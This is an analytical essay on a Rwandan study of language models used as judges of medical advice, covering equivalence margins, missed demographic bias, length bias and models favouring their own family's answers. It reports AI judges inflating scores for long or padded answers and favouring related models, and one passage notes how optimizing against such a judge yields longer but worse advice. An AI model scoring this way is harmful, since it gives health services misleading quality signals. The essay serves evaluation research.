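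The choice of margin also affected Claude's result. In the example of the clinician who gives 60% of the answers a 5, Claude's interval corresponds to a difference of between −0.16 and +0.03 points in the expected score, which is entirely within the 0.20-point margin. Claude's result was inconclusive on the odds ratio but would have been equivalent on the expected score, because the odds-ratio margin is about half as wide in this example. The exact conversion depends on how the doctors' scores are spread, but Claude's narrow failure on the overall test doesn't mean much.

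A judge can also have an overall odds ratio near 1 while being too lenient on some criteria and too harsh on others, because the overall figure averages 11 criteria with equal weight and opposite errors can cancel out. Claude made errors in both directions, so its results on individual criteria are more informative than its overall odds ratio.

### The count by criterion

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent to the doctors | Pattern on the other criteria |
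|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 of 11 | Split between mild leniency and harshness |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Split between mild leniency and harshness |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Harsh on 8 |
| Gemini | 1 of 11 | Lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Split between mild leniency and harshness |

The five judges were found equivalent to the clinicians in 10 of 55 comparisons. Williams and colleagues give GPT-5 two matches in their results section but one in their discussion. The results figure is the better one to use because that section lists the counts for all five judges together.

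The written results don't list the four criteria on which Claude matched the clinicians. No judge was equivalent on potential for demographic bias, and every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on inclusion of irrelevant content, so Claude's four must be among the other nine. Claude might be useful for monitoring safety if they include both harm criteria, but if they are criteria such as clear communication and logical reasoning, it would be useful mainly for checking how well an answer is written.

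For the same reason, 4 of 11 shouldn't be read as a score of 36%. The count gives equal weight to a wrong dose and a clumsy sentence. The criteria also overlap, so a judge that misses one kind of medical error may fail on several of them at once. The halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an answer influences its separate scores, is a further complication. *LLM Judges as Raters* examined whether AI judges show more of this effect than trained people and reached no firm conclusion. In one comparison the judges seemed at least as prone to it, but a closer check using the same scoring instruments for both groups found no clear excess in the judges.

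The count is also a poor way to rank judges because it ignores the size of their misses. GPT-5 beats GPT-OSS by 2 to 0, although GPT-5 was harsh on eight criteria and GPT-OSS often missed by only a little. By the same count, a judge that hits two criteria and misses nine by a full point beats one that misses all eleven by 0.25 points, though most people would prefer the judge with the smaller misses.

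### How the count depends on the margin

If Williams and colleagues had chosen a wider margin, every judge would have matched the clinicians on at least as many criteria, because a range that fits inside 0.20 points also fits inside 0.30. Claude, MedGemma and GPT-OSS would probably have gained the most, since some of their misses were mild. GPT-5 and Gemini differ from the clinician by about half a point in the worked example, so if that example is typical, a margin of 0.30 would have changed few of their results. With a margin of 0.10, some of the ten matches would probably have become inconclusive.

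Whether 0.20 points is a reasonable margin depends on what a health service wants to find out. In the earlier benchmark, Gemini-2's answers scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners' on average, so a judge could be wrong by 0.20 about either of them and still put them in the right order. But the top three models were within 0.07 points of one another on the English questions, so an error of 0.20 in favour of one of them could change their order. The largest gap between these three models that Rutunda and colleagues single out is on omission of important information, where o3-mini was 0.21 points behind Gemini-2 and 0.19 behind GPT-4o, which is about the size of the error the equivalence test allows.

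It would also help to know whether a doctor could pass the same test. Williams and colleagues didn't score any of their six doctors against the rest in this way, but there is some evidence from South Africa. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had panels of two specialists score diagnoses of hospital patients from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Other panels then rescored 30 of the diagnoses. Their scores were lower than the original panels' by 0.10 points for patient safety, 0.37 for the list of alternative diagnoses, 0.40 for the diagnosis itself and 0.67 for reasoning, so three of the four differences were larger than 0.20.

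With only 30 diagnoses, each of these figures could be off by half a point or more, and the panels who scored second had less information about the patients. But a margin of 0.20 still looks hard for people to meet too. A judge that falls outside it may still be closer to the Rwandan doctors than another group of Rwandan doctors would be. The Rwandan test doesn't account for this, because it measures each judge's distance from the middle estimate for these six doctors, as if six others would have given the same average.

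With a very wide margin, a judge could count as equivalent to the doctors without finding any of the faults they found. Suppose the doctors average 4.6 on a criterion because they find a fault in a minority of the answers. A judge that gives every answer a 5 would be 0.4 points too high, so it would pass with a margin of 0.50. Even with the actual margin of 0.20, such a judge would pass on any criterion where the doctors averaged 4.8 or more.

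### Equal averages can hide different scores

The most serious weakness of the test is that it compares averages. Suppose the clinicians score four answers 5, 3, 5 and 3, and a judge scores them 3, 5, 3 and 5. Both average 4, so the difference in expected score is zero and the judge looks equivalent to the clinicians. But the judge gave 5s to the two answers the clinicians found mediocre and 3s to the two they found good. Quadratic-weighted kappa is −1, the lowest possible value. A judge that gave all four answers a 4 without reading them would also have the right average, with a kappa of 0.

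Real judges do better than this. The average kappa between a model and a clinician in Rwanda was 0.22, so the models agreed at least somewhat with the clinicians about which answers were better. But with agreement this low, a finding that a judge is equivalent to the clinicians should not give anyone much confidence in its score for a single answer.

Errors can also cancel out more systematically. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on the clock drawing test, which screens for dementia by asking a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers picked 597 drawings, with almost equal numbers at each score.

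GPT-5 was within one point of the reference score for 92% of the clock drawings, about as good as a program trained specially for the task. But it often scored the worst drawings too high and the best too low, and such errors partly cancel in an average. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Thirty example drawings, five for each score, raised its share of correct scores from 22% to 52% for the perfect clocks, but only from 35% to 41% for the unrecognisable ones.

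If an AI judge did the same with medical advice, it would score the most dangerous answers too high. The Rwandan test could easily miss this because most of the answers were good, so inflated scores for a few bad ones would barely move the average. The standard ordinal model doesn't represent this pattern well either, because it gives each rater a single shift, up or down. Williams and colleagues report that their model fitted the data well, which makes a very strong pattern of this kind less likely but doesn't rule it out for the rare bad answers.

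A judge found equivalent to the clinicians is most useful for tracking averages. A ministry could use one to check whether its advice service still scores about 4.5, as it did last month. But to stop dangerous answers before they reach a health worker, the ministry would need a judge that is right about individual answers.

### Errors that a health service can correct

A judge that fails the test can still be useful if its errors are consistent. If GPT-5 always scored exactly 0.57 points lower than the doctors, a health service could add 0.57 to every score to match the doctors' scores. Doctors would first need to score a sample of answers to measure the offset, and the service could then use the judge alone for the rest.

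Rouillard and colleagues tried this in South Africa with three judges, including the same versions of Claude and Gemini that Williams and colleagues used. All three judges scored too low, by between 0.66 and about 1.3 points depending on the judge and the quality being scored. The researchers corrected each judge's scores using 330 diagnoses that specialists had also scored. For example, if the specialists averaged 4 on the diagnoses that a judge scored 3, that judge's 3 became a 4. They required only that the correction never put a judge's higher score below one of its lower scores.

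The correction removed the offset completely, but large errors remained. Before the correction, Claude's scores for the diagnosis were 1.00 point too low on average, and their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 1.50 points. The average squared error was therefore 2.25, with 1.00 coming from the steady offset and 1.25 from disagreement that varied from one diagnosis to the next. Removing the offset leaves a typical error of about 1.1, the square root of 1.25. The measured error after the correction was 1.04. Across the three judges and four qualities, it ranged from 1.04 to 1.40.

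An error of about one point on a five-point scale is large for a single answer. If the errors are independent, however, a typical error of 1.04 points per answer would leave an error of only about 0.03 points in the average over 1,000 answers. A judge with a large but steady offset can be a better choice than one with no offset and a lot of random disagreement, because a service can correct the offset after one round of scoring by doctors. The count of matched criteria might suggest the opposite.

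Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a more detailed correction. Like Williams and colleagues, they use an ordinal model with cutoffs, but they give the judge its own cutoffs and split its underlying score for an answer into two parts. The first is people's underlying score, multiplied by a number that reflects how strongly the judge responds to what people value. The second is the effect of features, such as length, that sway the judge more or less than people. The researchers fit the model to a small set of human scores, then run it backwards to estimate the scores people would have given. In tests with six judges and two general collections of chatbot answers, the corrected scores agreed with human ratings better than the raw scores did.

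Running the formula backwards means dividing by a number that measures how strongly the judge responds to quality. If a judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad, that number is close to zero. Dividing by it then magnifies every random error, and no correction can recover distinctions the judge didn't make.

A correction may also fail to carry over to a new setting. Gemini was lenient on eight of eleven criteria in Rwanda, but in South Africa it scored about a point too low on all four qualities. The tasks differed, because the judges in South Africa compared each answer with the specialists' own diagnosis. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, found a similar change on a single set of answers about diabetes treatment. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, once from their own knowledge and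 once with a detailed rubric for each patient. The average scores for the seven questions were all between 74 and 78 without the rubric, and between 27 and 66 with it. Telling the judges to be strict instead of lenient lowered the scores by only about 2 points. A health service that changed its rubric would therefore need a new sample of scores from its doctors.

Harsh judges may be easier to correct than lenient ones. In the worked example, Gemini gives a 5 to 90% of the answers and the clinician to only 60%, so the clinician would have scored at least a third of Gemini's fives lower, but there is no way to tell which ones from the score alone. GPT-5 spreads its scores for the same answers over more of the scale, which gives a correction more differences to use, provided those differences reflect quality. At the extreme, nearly all the judges gave every answer a 5 for demographic bias. A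 correction could lower those scores to the doctors' average, but it couldn't identify which answers were biased.

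## Demographic bias that clinicians saw and the judges did not

The doctors scored some answers below 5 on potential for demographic bias, where 5 means that an answer treats people fairly, but the LLM judges hardly ever did. Williams and colleagues write in their results section that virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. In their discussion, they go further and write that none of the five models found bias in any of the roughly 3,000 answers.

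No judge was equivalent to the doctors on this criterion, and pooling the judges' scores didn't help because averaging fives still gives five. A health service that relied on one of these judges would see no sign of bias, however its advice treated women, old people or the poor. Williams and colleagues call this a critical weakness and warn that it could prolong existing health inequalities. How serious the weakness is depends on what the doctors saw, which is harder to establish than how the judges scored.

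### How often the doctors marked answers down

The study's main text doesn't report how many answers the doctors marked down for bias, or by how many points. It includes a chart of the scores that the statistical model predicts for each rater, and the examples of biased answers are in a supplementary table. The doctors' individual scores are public, so a reader could count the marked-down answers.

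The published results set some limits on how often the doctors marked answers down for bias. The equivalence test has a margin of 0.20 points, so a judge that gives only 5s passes if the doctors average more than 4.8. These judges gave almost only 5s and didn't pass, so the doctors probably averaged about 4.8 or lower, which means they took off about 0.2 points or more per answer. If they took off one point each time they saw bias, they marked down at least one answer in five, and if they gave a 1 each time, at least one in 20.

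Rutunda and colleagues report that in the earlier benchmark, Gemini-2 scored at least 0.38 points higher than the general practitioners on every criterion. The maximum score was 5, so the general practitioners can't have averaged more than 4.62 for demographic bias. On this criterion, Rwandan doctors found more fault with answers from other Rwandan clinicians than with those from any of the five models.

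A Kenyan study that shares two authors with the Rwandan one had a different result. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six family physicians used a similar set of 11 criteria to score answers to 507 questions from nurses. The answers came from five models and a group of Kenyan doctors, just over half of them in their first year of work. For avoiding demographic bias, the doctors' answers averaged 4.86 and the models' answers averaged 4.91 to 4.94.

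A judge that gave every answer a 5 would have scored only 0.06 to 0.14 points above the physicians' averages in Kenya, close enough to count as equivalent to them. A judge could therefore fail in Rwanda and pass in Kenya while ignoring the content of the answers in both countries. The Kenyan averages are even biased slightly downward, because the researchers kept the lower score whenever two physicians differed by a point.

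### Why percentage agreement hides the failure

A judge that never reports bias can seem very accurate if bias is rare. Suppose two clinicians read 100 answers and each flags 5 as biased, including 2 that both flag. They agree on those 2 and on the 92 that neither flagged, or 94% of the answers. A judge that flags nothing agrees with each clinician on 95%, because it disagrees only on the 5 answers that clinician flagged.

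| Raters compared | Agreement | Kappa | A clinician's flags that the other rater also raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 94% | 0.37 | 2 of 5 |
| A clinician and a judge that flags nothing | 95% | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 95% of answers, while the clinicians agree with each other on 94%. Kappa corrects for chance by comparing the actual disagreement with the disagreement chance would produce. Two raters who each flag 5% of answers at random would disagree on 9.5% of them. The clinicians disagree on 6%, so their kappa is 1 − 6 ÷ 9.5, or 0.37. The judge disagrees with the clinicians on 5% of answers, the same as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

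Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, found almost the same pattern in real data. They had three small language models, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, label chatbot answers to simulated mental health patients. One label marked answers that suggested laboratory tests or a specialist, which few answers did. Llama and OLMo agreed on this label for 97.58% of the answers, but their kappa was 0.000. OLMo and Qwen agreed for 96.24%, with a kappa of 0.375.

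The figures are consistent if Llama never used the label, OLMo used it on about 2.4% of answers and Qwen on about 3.8%, with OLMo and Qwen both using it on 1.2%. Llama and OLMo would then have the highest agreement of any pair on this label, but only on answers that neither of them labelled.

Kappa is unstable when flags are this rare. If the two clinicians in the example had shared one flag instead of two, their kappa would drop from 0.37 to 0.16, and with three it would rise to 0.58. The last column of the table is more useful to a health service because it shows the share of problems found by one clinician that the other rater would also find. To measure that share well, researchers need many flagged answers, and a random sample of mostly good advice may contain few.

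### Three meanings of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three problems in medical advice. Suppose a 16-year-old girl asks a community health worker about contraception, and the health worker passes the question on.

The reply might scold her for asking, or assume that she is promiscuous. This bias is in the wording or reasoning of a single answer, so an attentive rater can find it by reading that answer. Bias in a single answer can also be a false medical claim. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how language models explain childhood obesity, cites earlier research in which four commercial models repeated discredited medical claims about race. A rater can spot such a claim, but only with the medical knowledge to recognise it as false.

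The reply might instead politely tell her to come back with a parent, while a boy of the same age who asks the same thing gets condoms and clear instructions. Each reply looks acceptable alone, so a reader can see the unfairness only by comparing the two.

Or the reply might recommend a method that the nearest health centre doesn't stock. That is poor advice for the place, even if every patient there would get it, and the Rwandan rubric covers it under understanding of local context. This criterion overlaps with the one for bias where money is involved. If the clinic has the method but the girl's family can't afford it, one rater might take off a point for local context and another for bias against the poor.

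In the Rwandan study, neither the doctors nor the judges could have detected unequal advice across patients, because the judges saw one answer at a time and the doctors could compare only answers about the same patient. The doctors must have objected to something in individual answers or missing from them.

### Testing by changing the patient

Researchers usually use counterfactual tests to look for unequal advice. They change a detail about the patient that shouldn't affect the advice, ask the model again and compare the answers.

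In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi took 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and added a patient description before each one. The six descriptions made the patient a man or a woman and White, Black or Hispanic. Across six models, the chosen answer differed from the answer to the original question in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. MedGemma, one of the judges in the Rwandan study, was the most consistent of the six models.

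That figure almost certainly overstates the effect of race and sex. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their output partly random, so some answers would have changed anyway. The added descriptions also gave most patients an age of 45, regardless of what the rest of the question said. One altered question described the same patient, in a single sentence, as a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman with double vision. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and present their result as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often models discriminate.

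An answer that changes with the patient's demographics can be justified. In the South African study of AI judges, Rouillard and colleagues describe a stroke patient for whom the specialists considered a proposed diagnosis dangerous, because doctors manage a stroke differently in a younger person. The AI judges couldn't take the patient's age into account because they hadn't received it. Somebody with medical knowledge and the patient's details has to decide which differences are justified.

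An AI judge can help test for bias without having to recognise it. Liu and colleagues asked their judges simpler questions, such as whether an answer told the patient to seek medical care, and then compared how often each label applied to patients of different races and genders. They found no significant differences.

The results for writing style show a weakness of this method. Liu and colleagues compared patients who gave few details with patients who gave many. Both judges read the same answers, but OLMo found that patients who gave few details were more often told to seek care, while Qwen found that they were less often told to. Both differences were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers use several judges and publish how much the judges agree.

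A Rwandan version would be easy to set up. The health workers had instructions to include the patient's age and gender, so researchers could change those details in the existing questions and ask the models again. At the average price Rutunda and colleagues report for an English answer, answering all 524 questions again would cost less than two dollars per model. The main expense would be paying Rwandan clinicians to decide which differences matter.

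### The better result on local context

Williams and colleagues consider understanding of local context closely related to demographic bias, but the judges didn't fail on it in the same way. They used more of the scale instead of treating every answer as perfect, though this doesn't show that they judged local context well.

The contrast shows that the judges didn't ignore everything social or cultural, or give 5s on every criterion that depends on knowledge of Rwanda. They had the same kind of short description for both criteria.

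Local fit may be easier to judge from the text than demographic bias. An answer can rest on the unstated assumption that a patient can read, or can leave her children for a day, without containing any word that looks prejudiced. Local fit leaves clearer signs. An answer that mentions the health centre, the district hospital and what a village family is likely to have at home shows some awareness of Rwanda. An answer written for a city hospital lacks these details, and models often make this mistake. *Africa Health Check*, a study of cultural bias in language models, found that they tend to default to Western treatments and that adapting the prompt reduces this tendency, more in some models than in others.

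The judges may also have marked down some of the same faults as the doctors, but under a different criterion. If an answer recommends a drug that a poor family can't afford, a judge might lower its score for local context and leave the bias score at 5. Comparing the two scores on the answers that the doctors flagged would show whether this happened. If those answers scored low for local context, the judges missed less than their bias scores suggest.

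### Why the judges gave full marks

Williams and colleagues conclude that the models can't detect the bias. The best evidence for this is that five models from three companies all behaved similarly. General leniency doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5 graded more harshly than the doctors on 8 of the 11 criteria, yet it too reportedly found no bias. If the models learned from text in which Rwandan society rarely appears, they may be unable to identify which patients a careless answer would put at a disadvantage.

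*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge and the model it scores can have the same gaps in knowledge if they learned from the same data. The judge then misses exactly the errors that the other model makes. This could have happened in Rwanda, where OpenAI and Google supplied models both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. But the judges also gave full marks to the answers from Rwandan clinicians, which the doctors scored lowest for bias, so any shared gap would have to concern Rwandan society and not just the habits of language models.

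The prompt may also have given the judges too little guidance. The rubric describes bias in general terms and doesn't specify whether raters should look for open prejudice or for subtler assumptions about money, schooling and family. A model that looks for slurs and stereotypes will find few, because developers train their models to avoid them. The doctors could use their experience to interpret the rubric. However, the local context criterion is evidence against this explanation, because its instructions were just as brief and the judges still varied their scores on it.

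The four scored examples in the prompt could explain that difference. If the researchers drew them at random and the doctors marked down 5% of answers for bias, the chance that all four examples scored 5 on this criterion is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If the doctors marked down 20%, the chance is still 41%. The judges may well have seen no example of an answer that scored below 5 for bias. Lower scores for local context were probably more common, so the examples for that criterion would have varied more. Checking the scores of the four examples would show whether this explanation is possible, and a new run with one low-scoring example would test it.

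Examples alone probably don't fully determine how a judge scores, since GPT-5 and Gemini were given the same four and their scores still differed widely on most criteria. But a judge that is shown only perfect scores, and no reason to deduct points, has little basis for scoring any lower.

The doctors may also have used the criterion more broadly than its name suggests. In PATH's example rubric, an answer earns a 5 only if it is free of bias and also attends to the needs of particular groups. A three-line reply that names a drug and a dose is free of bias but doesn't attend to any group's needs, so a doctor could reasonably give it a 4. This would explain why the clinicians' short answers scored worse than the models' long ones. A halo effect could also have lowered the clinicians' scores.

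The Kenyan results make this explanation more convincing. The Kenyan doctors' answers were also short, with a median of 100 words, and physicians gave them low scores on most criteria, including averages of 2.58 for omissions and 2.86 for following guidelines. But the answers averaged 4.86 for avoiding bias, within 0.1 points of every model. In Rwanda, the gap on this criterion between the general practitioners and Gemini-2 was at least 0.38. The Kenyan physicians evidently judged bias separately from overall quality, which the Rwandan doctors may not have done.

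The physicians in Kenya had 10 to 16 years of experience, compared with three to five for the Rwandan raters. The physicians had also scored AI answers before, and they discussed the meaning of each criterion before starting. The Rwandan answers may still have contained more bias, because the questions came from community health workers instead of nurses and different clinicians answered them.

The available evidence can't separate these explanations, and several may be true. Two deserve more attention than Williams and colleagues give them. The examples in the prompt could explain why the judges did better on local context, and the doctors' broad reading of the criterion could explain why the doctors in Rwanda and Kenya scored so differently.

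### Whether models can recognise bias

The study shows that five models from 2025 didn't report the bias that a group of Rwandan doctors reported. Williams and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models, already known to produce biased text, also "cannot recognise biased output". The study is too limited to show that, because each model got one prompt, which nobody revised, and had to score ten other qualities in the same reply.

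Purkayastha and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o mini, a small and older OpenAI model. They gave it two explanations of the same case, one with the patient's race and sex and one without, and asked whether the first relied on a stereotype. It flagged 3,128 comparisons (58%), rating 24 of them as clinically dangerous and most of the others as misleading.

These flags don't show that GPT-4o mini can detect bias either, because no clinician checked them. Nearly two thirds fell into a category called "other". One flag concerned the 45-year-old man who became a 25-year-old woman. The model being tested had switched its answer to a tumour, and GPT-4o mini attributed the change to a stereotype about white men. The garbled description of the patient is at least as likely to be the cause.

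A language model may flag bias almost never or more than half the time, depending on the question it is asked. A health service could get either result by changing its prompt, and it couldn't tell from the number of flags alone which prompt was better.

A small experiment with the public Rwandan scores would be more informative. Researchers could pair answers that the doctors marked down for bias with answers to the same questions that got a 5, and ask a judge which is less fair. If the judge picked the marked-down answer much more than half the time, it would be detecting a difference that its scores under the original prompt didn't show. The paired answers would need similar scores on the other criteria, since otherwise the judge could succeed by picking the answer that was worse overall.

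If the judge did no better than chance, the models might be unable to detect the bias, or the doctors might have been rating something other than bias. New raters could help distinguish between these explanations by agreeing on what counts as unfair, then rating the same answers without seeing the earlier scores.

### Who else has checked

The choice of raters matters more for this criterion than for most. Doctors can spot a wrong dose, but they may miss a slight that a patient who has been turned away from a clinic might notice. Some evaluations of medical models therefore collect ratings from health equity specialists and members of the public as well as physicians. All the raters in Rwanda were general practitioners from one hospital, and they may have missed some bias too. If they did, the judges missed more than the scores show.

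There is little African evidence to compare with the Rwandan study's. In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji and Nimo (2024) present a large collection of medical questions from across Africa and list demographic bias among the things they assessed in 30 models. In a Google Research account of the project, also titled *AfriMed-QA*, Asiedu (2025) describes how clinicians and members of the public rated answers to 3,000 of the questions without knowing who had written the answers. The researchers adapted their criteria from an earlier set that included demographic bias, but Asiedu describes the clinicians rating correctness, local fit, omissions, invented facts and harm, and gives no scores for bias. The public rated relevance, helpfulness and local fit.

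Few researchers have examined how AI judges handle demographic bias. Li and colleagues screened 11,727 publications and found 49 studies that used language models as judges in health care. In 36 of them, the researchers didn't test the judges for any bias, even a simple one such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Only one of the 49 studies assessed demographic bias.

For that study, Li and colleagues cite MedHELM, a large test of medical language models. But Williams and colleagues write that the MedHELM researchers didn't look into specific weaknesses of their judges. Both statements can be true if MedHELM tested the models' answers for bias but not whether the judges could recognise it. In that case, the Rwandan study tested something that none of the 49 studies did.

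## How length, authorship and language moved the scores

Williams and colleagues looked at whether three things besides the quality of the advice moved raters' scores: the length of the answer, whether the rater and the author were of the same kind, and the language. Length affected three of the judges much more than it affected the doctors. The doctors scored answers from fellow clinicians more generously than the judges did. In Kinyarwanda, three judges' scores clearly moved further from the doctors' scores, and one judge's moved closer.

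### Longer answers, higher scores

The study measures answer length in standard deviations. The odds ratio is the factor by which a rater's odds of giving a higher score change when an answer is one standard deviation longer. In the last column of the table, every rater starts at a 60% chance of giving a 5, so differences between raters come only from the effect of length.

| Rater | Odds ratio per unit of length (95% credible interval) | Chance of a 5 for an answer one unit longer |
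|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 (1.06 to 1.16) | 62% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 (1.16 to 1.24) | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 (1.16 to 1.23) | 64% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 (1.91 to 2.05) | 75% |
| Claude | 2.57 (2.48 to 2.65) | 79% |
| Gemini | 3.38 (3.24 to 3.53) | 84% |

These ratios multiply with each added unit of length. If one answer is two units longer than another, its odds of a higher score rise by a factor of 1.44 with clinicians as judges, 6.6 with Claude and 11.4 with Gemini. A two-unit difference is plausible between a clinician's few lines and a model's full page.

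The researchers instructed all five judges in the prompt not to let length affect their scores. This didn't remove the effect of length for GPT-OSS, Claude or Gemini. It may have reduced the effect, but the researchers didn't run the judges without the instruction to compare.

A ratio of 1 isn't necessarily the right target. Longer answers often contain more of what a health worker needs, so a judge that scored only content could still give them higher scores. Williams and colleagues suggest that a preference for comprehensive answers may explain the pattern. If the clinicians' 1.20 reflects what the extra text was worth, GPT-5 gave length about the right weight, while Claude and Gemini gave it far too much.

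Every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on irrelevant content, while the scores for omissions showed no such pattern. So the judges were better at noticing missing content than superfluous content. An extra paragraph can raise such a judge's score for omissions with little or no loss on irrelevance. This is evidence against a more charitable explanation of the high ratios, that Claude might simply be better than a busy doctor at noticing what a long answer adds.

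This asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because MedGemma was also too lenient on irrelevant content and had the weakest preference for length of all the raters. It would help to know the effect of length on each criterion, but the published ratios combine all 11. A judge that rewards completeness should score longer answers higher on omissions but not on, say, medical consensus.

The judges may also have lacked the knowledge to recognize irrelevant material. Gemini-2's remarks on the Gacaca courts, for example, are at least on topic, so a judge needs some knowledge of the health worker's job to mark them down. The doctors could also compare all the answers to a question, which makes it easier to notice when one takes a page to cover what another covers in a paragraph.

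Changing the answers is the best way to separate the effect of length from that of completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in automated judging, used two kinds of answer pairs. The first paired an answer with an expanded version of it, where a judge's preference for the longer version suggests a bias toward length itself. The second paired a complete answer with a truncated one, where the longer answer is better.

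Three of the five judges favoured answers expanded with padding, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. They could still recognise completeness, picking the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude slightly disfavoured the padded answers (−0.12) and picked the complete answer in 96% of cases.

That is a much better result for Claude than the odds ratio of 2.57 in Rwanda. The tasks differ, though, because padding is easier to spot when comparing two versions side by side than when scoring one answer alone. Claude's preference in Rwanda may also partly reflect completeness, but Claude was too lenient on irrelevant content there, so completeness may not explain all of it. Researchers could repeat the test with the Rwandan answers by padding some of the clinicians' replies with repetition and cutting essential advice from some of the models'.

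In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that only 8 used calibration, their term for procedures that reduce predictable biases, such as testing whether a judge favours longer answers. Almost all the studies relied on instructions in the prompt, and the Rwandan results show that an instruction can have little effect.

The danger is greatest when a team uses a judge to improve its product. If the team keeps whichever version Gemini scores higher, the answers will tend to get longer, and the scores will keep rising after the extra text has stopped helping. A health worker reading on a phone beside a patient would then get worse advice even though the scores had improved.

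### Clinicians and answers from other clinicians

To measure the effect of authorship, Williams and colleagues estimated how much more likely each rater was to give a high score to an answer from its own "family". An AI judge's family is the models from the same line, so GPT-5's would include GPT-4o, while the doctors' family is other clinicians.

| Rater | Odds ratio for answers from its own family (95% credible interval) |
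|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.65 (2.47 to 2.84) |
| Gemini | 1.66 (1.44 to 1.91) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.17 to 1.31) |
| GPT-OSS | 1.05 (0.98 to 1.13) |
| MedGemma | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.86) |

The study could not measure whether Claude favored its own model family because none of the answers came from an Anthropic model. GPT-OSS showed no clear preference for its own family, and MedGemma scored its own family lower.

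The clinicians' ratio shows that they favour human answers. This at first seems to contradict the earlier benchmark, in which the same doctors scored the local clinicians' answers below those of every model.

The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Suppose the doctors give the models' answers an average of 4.5 and the clinicians' answers 3.7, while the AI judges give them 4.6 and 3.3. The doctors put the models 0.8 points ahead, and the judges put them 1.3 ahead. The doctors rate the clinicians' answers below the models', but still higher than the judges do. The odds ratio of 2.65 makes sense as a measure of that difference between doctors and judges.

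Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how easy it is to confuse the two comparisons. They had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, though it could judge those of other models in its family. A judge's "support" for a family is the share of comparisons in which it picked that family's answer, with a tie counting as half.

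| Family | Own judge's support for the family | Own judge's average support for the other families | Other judges' average support for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

The obvious test is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. By that test, Qwen is heavily biased (0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160) and Yi isn't biased at all (−0.004). But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so every judge tended to prefer Qwen's and reject Yi's. In simplified form, support has three parts:

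support = 0.5 + strength of the answering family + affinity between judge and family

Comparing different judges' support for the same family cancels out differences in strength between families, which would remain in a comparison of one judge's support for different families. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each had a lift of 7.6 percentage points (0.620 − 0.544 for Qwen and 0.497 − 0.421 for Yi). All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

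As with Yi, the Rwandan doctors' own group wrote the weakest answers, by the doctors' own ratings. Their preference for their group's answers therefore shows only when their scores are compared with other raters' scores for the same answers.

Comparing the judges' scores with the doctors' can't show which group scored the answers wrongly. The doctors may have been too generous to their colleagues, or the judges may have been too hard on them. Three of the judges strongly favoured long answers, and the clinicians wrote short ones.

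As a rough calculation, suppose a clinician's answer is two units shorter than a model's. Its odds of a higher score fall by a factor of 11.4 with Gemini as the judge and 1.44 with the doctors, so Gemini's length penalty is about eight times as large. The same ratio is 4.6 for Claude, 2.7 for GPT-OSS, 1.0 for GPT-5 and 0.9 for MedGemma. The geometric mean for the five AI judges is 2.4, which is close to the doctors' 2.65 even though the calculation includes no effect of authorship.

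The calculation assumes a difference in length that the study doesn't report. It also applies only if the estimate for authorship doesn't already adjust for length, which is unclear from the main text. Comparing the doctors with GPT-5 alone would be a better check, because both had the same odds ratio for length. If the doctors still rated the human answers much more favorably than GPT-5 did, length couldn't be the reason.

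The doctors could also have had good grounds for their scores. They may have recognised local practice in their colleagues' advice, such as a referral that works in a Rwandan district or a drug the health centre stocks. An AI judge without information about local practice would give no credit for these details, and the doctors' better-informed scores would look like favouritism.

Or the raters may have recognised their colleagues' answers. According to Rutunda and colleagues, the director of clinical services at Butaro District Hospital recruited both the general practitioners who wrote answers and the doctors who scored them, so some may have known one another. Neither Rwandan paper states in its main text that the raters were blind to authorship. PATH's guide describes hiding the source, and Mwaniki and colleagues state that their Kenyan panels were blind, so the Rwandan doctors may well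 have been too. Even so, the length and layout of an answer could have revealed its author.

Most of the nurses preferred to write in Kinyarwanda, so some of the "human" answers that the raters read in English were GPT-4o translations. If GPT-5 gives higher scores to text from its own model family, it may have scored these translations higher too, and the study would then understate that preference.

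### Judges and their own relatives

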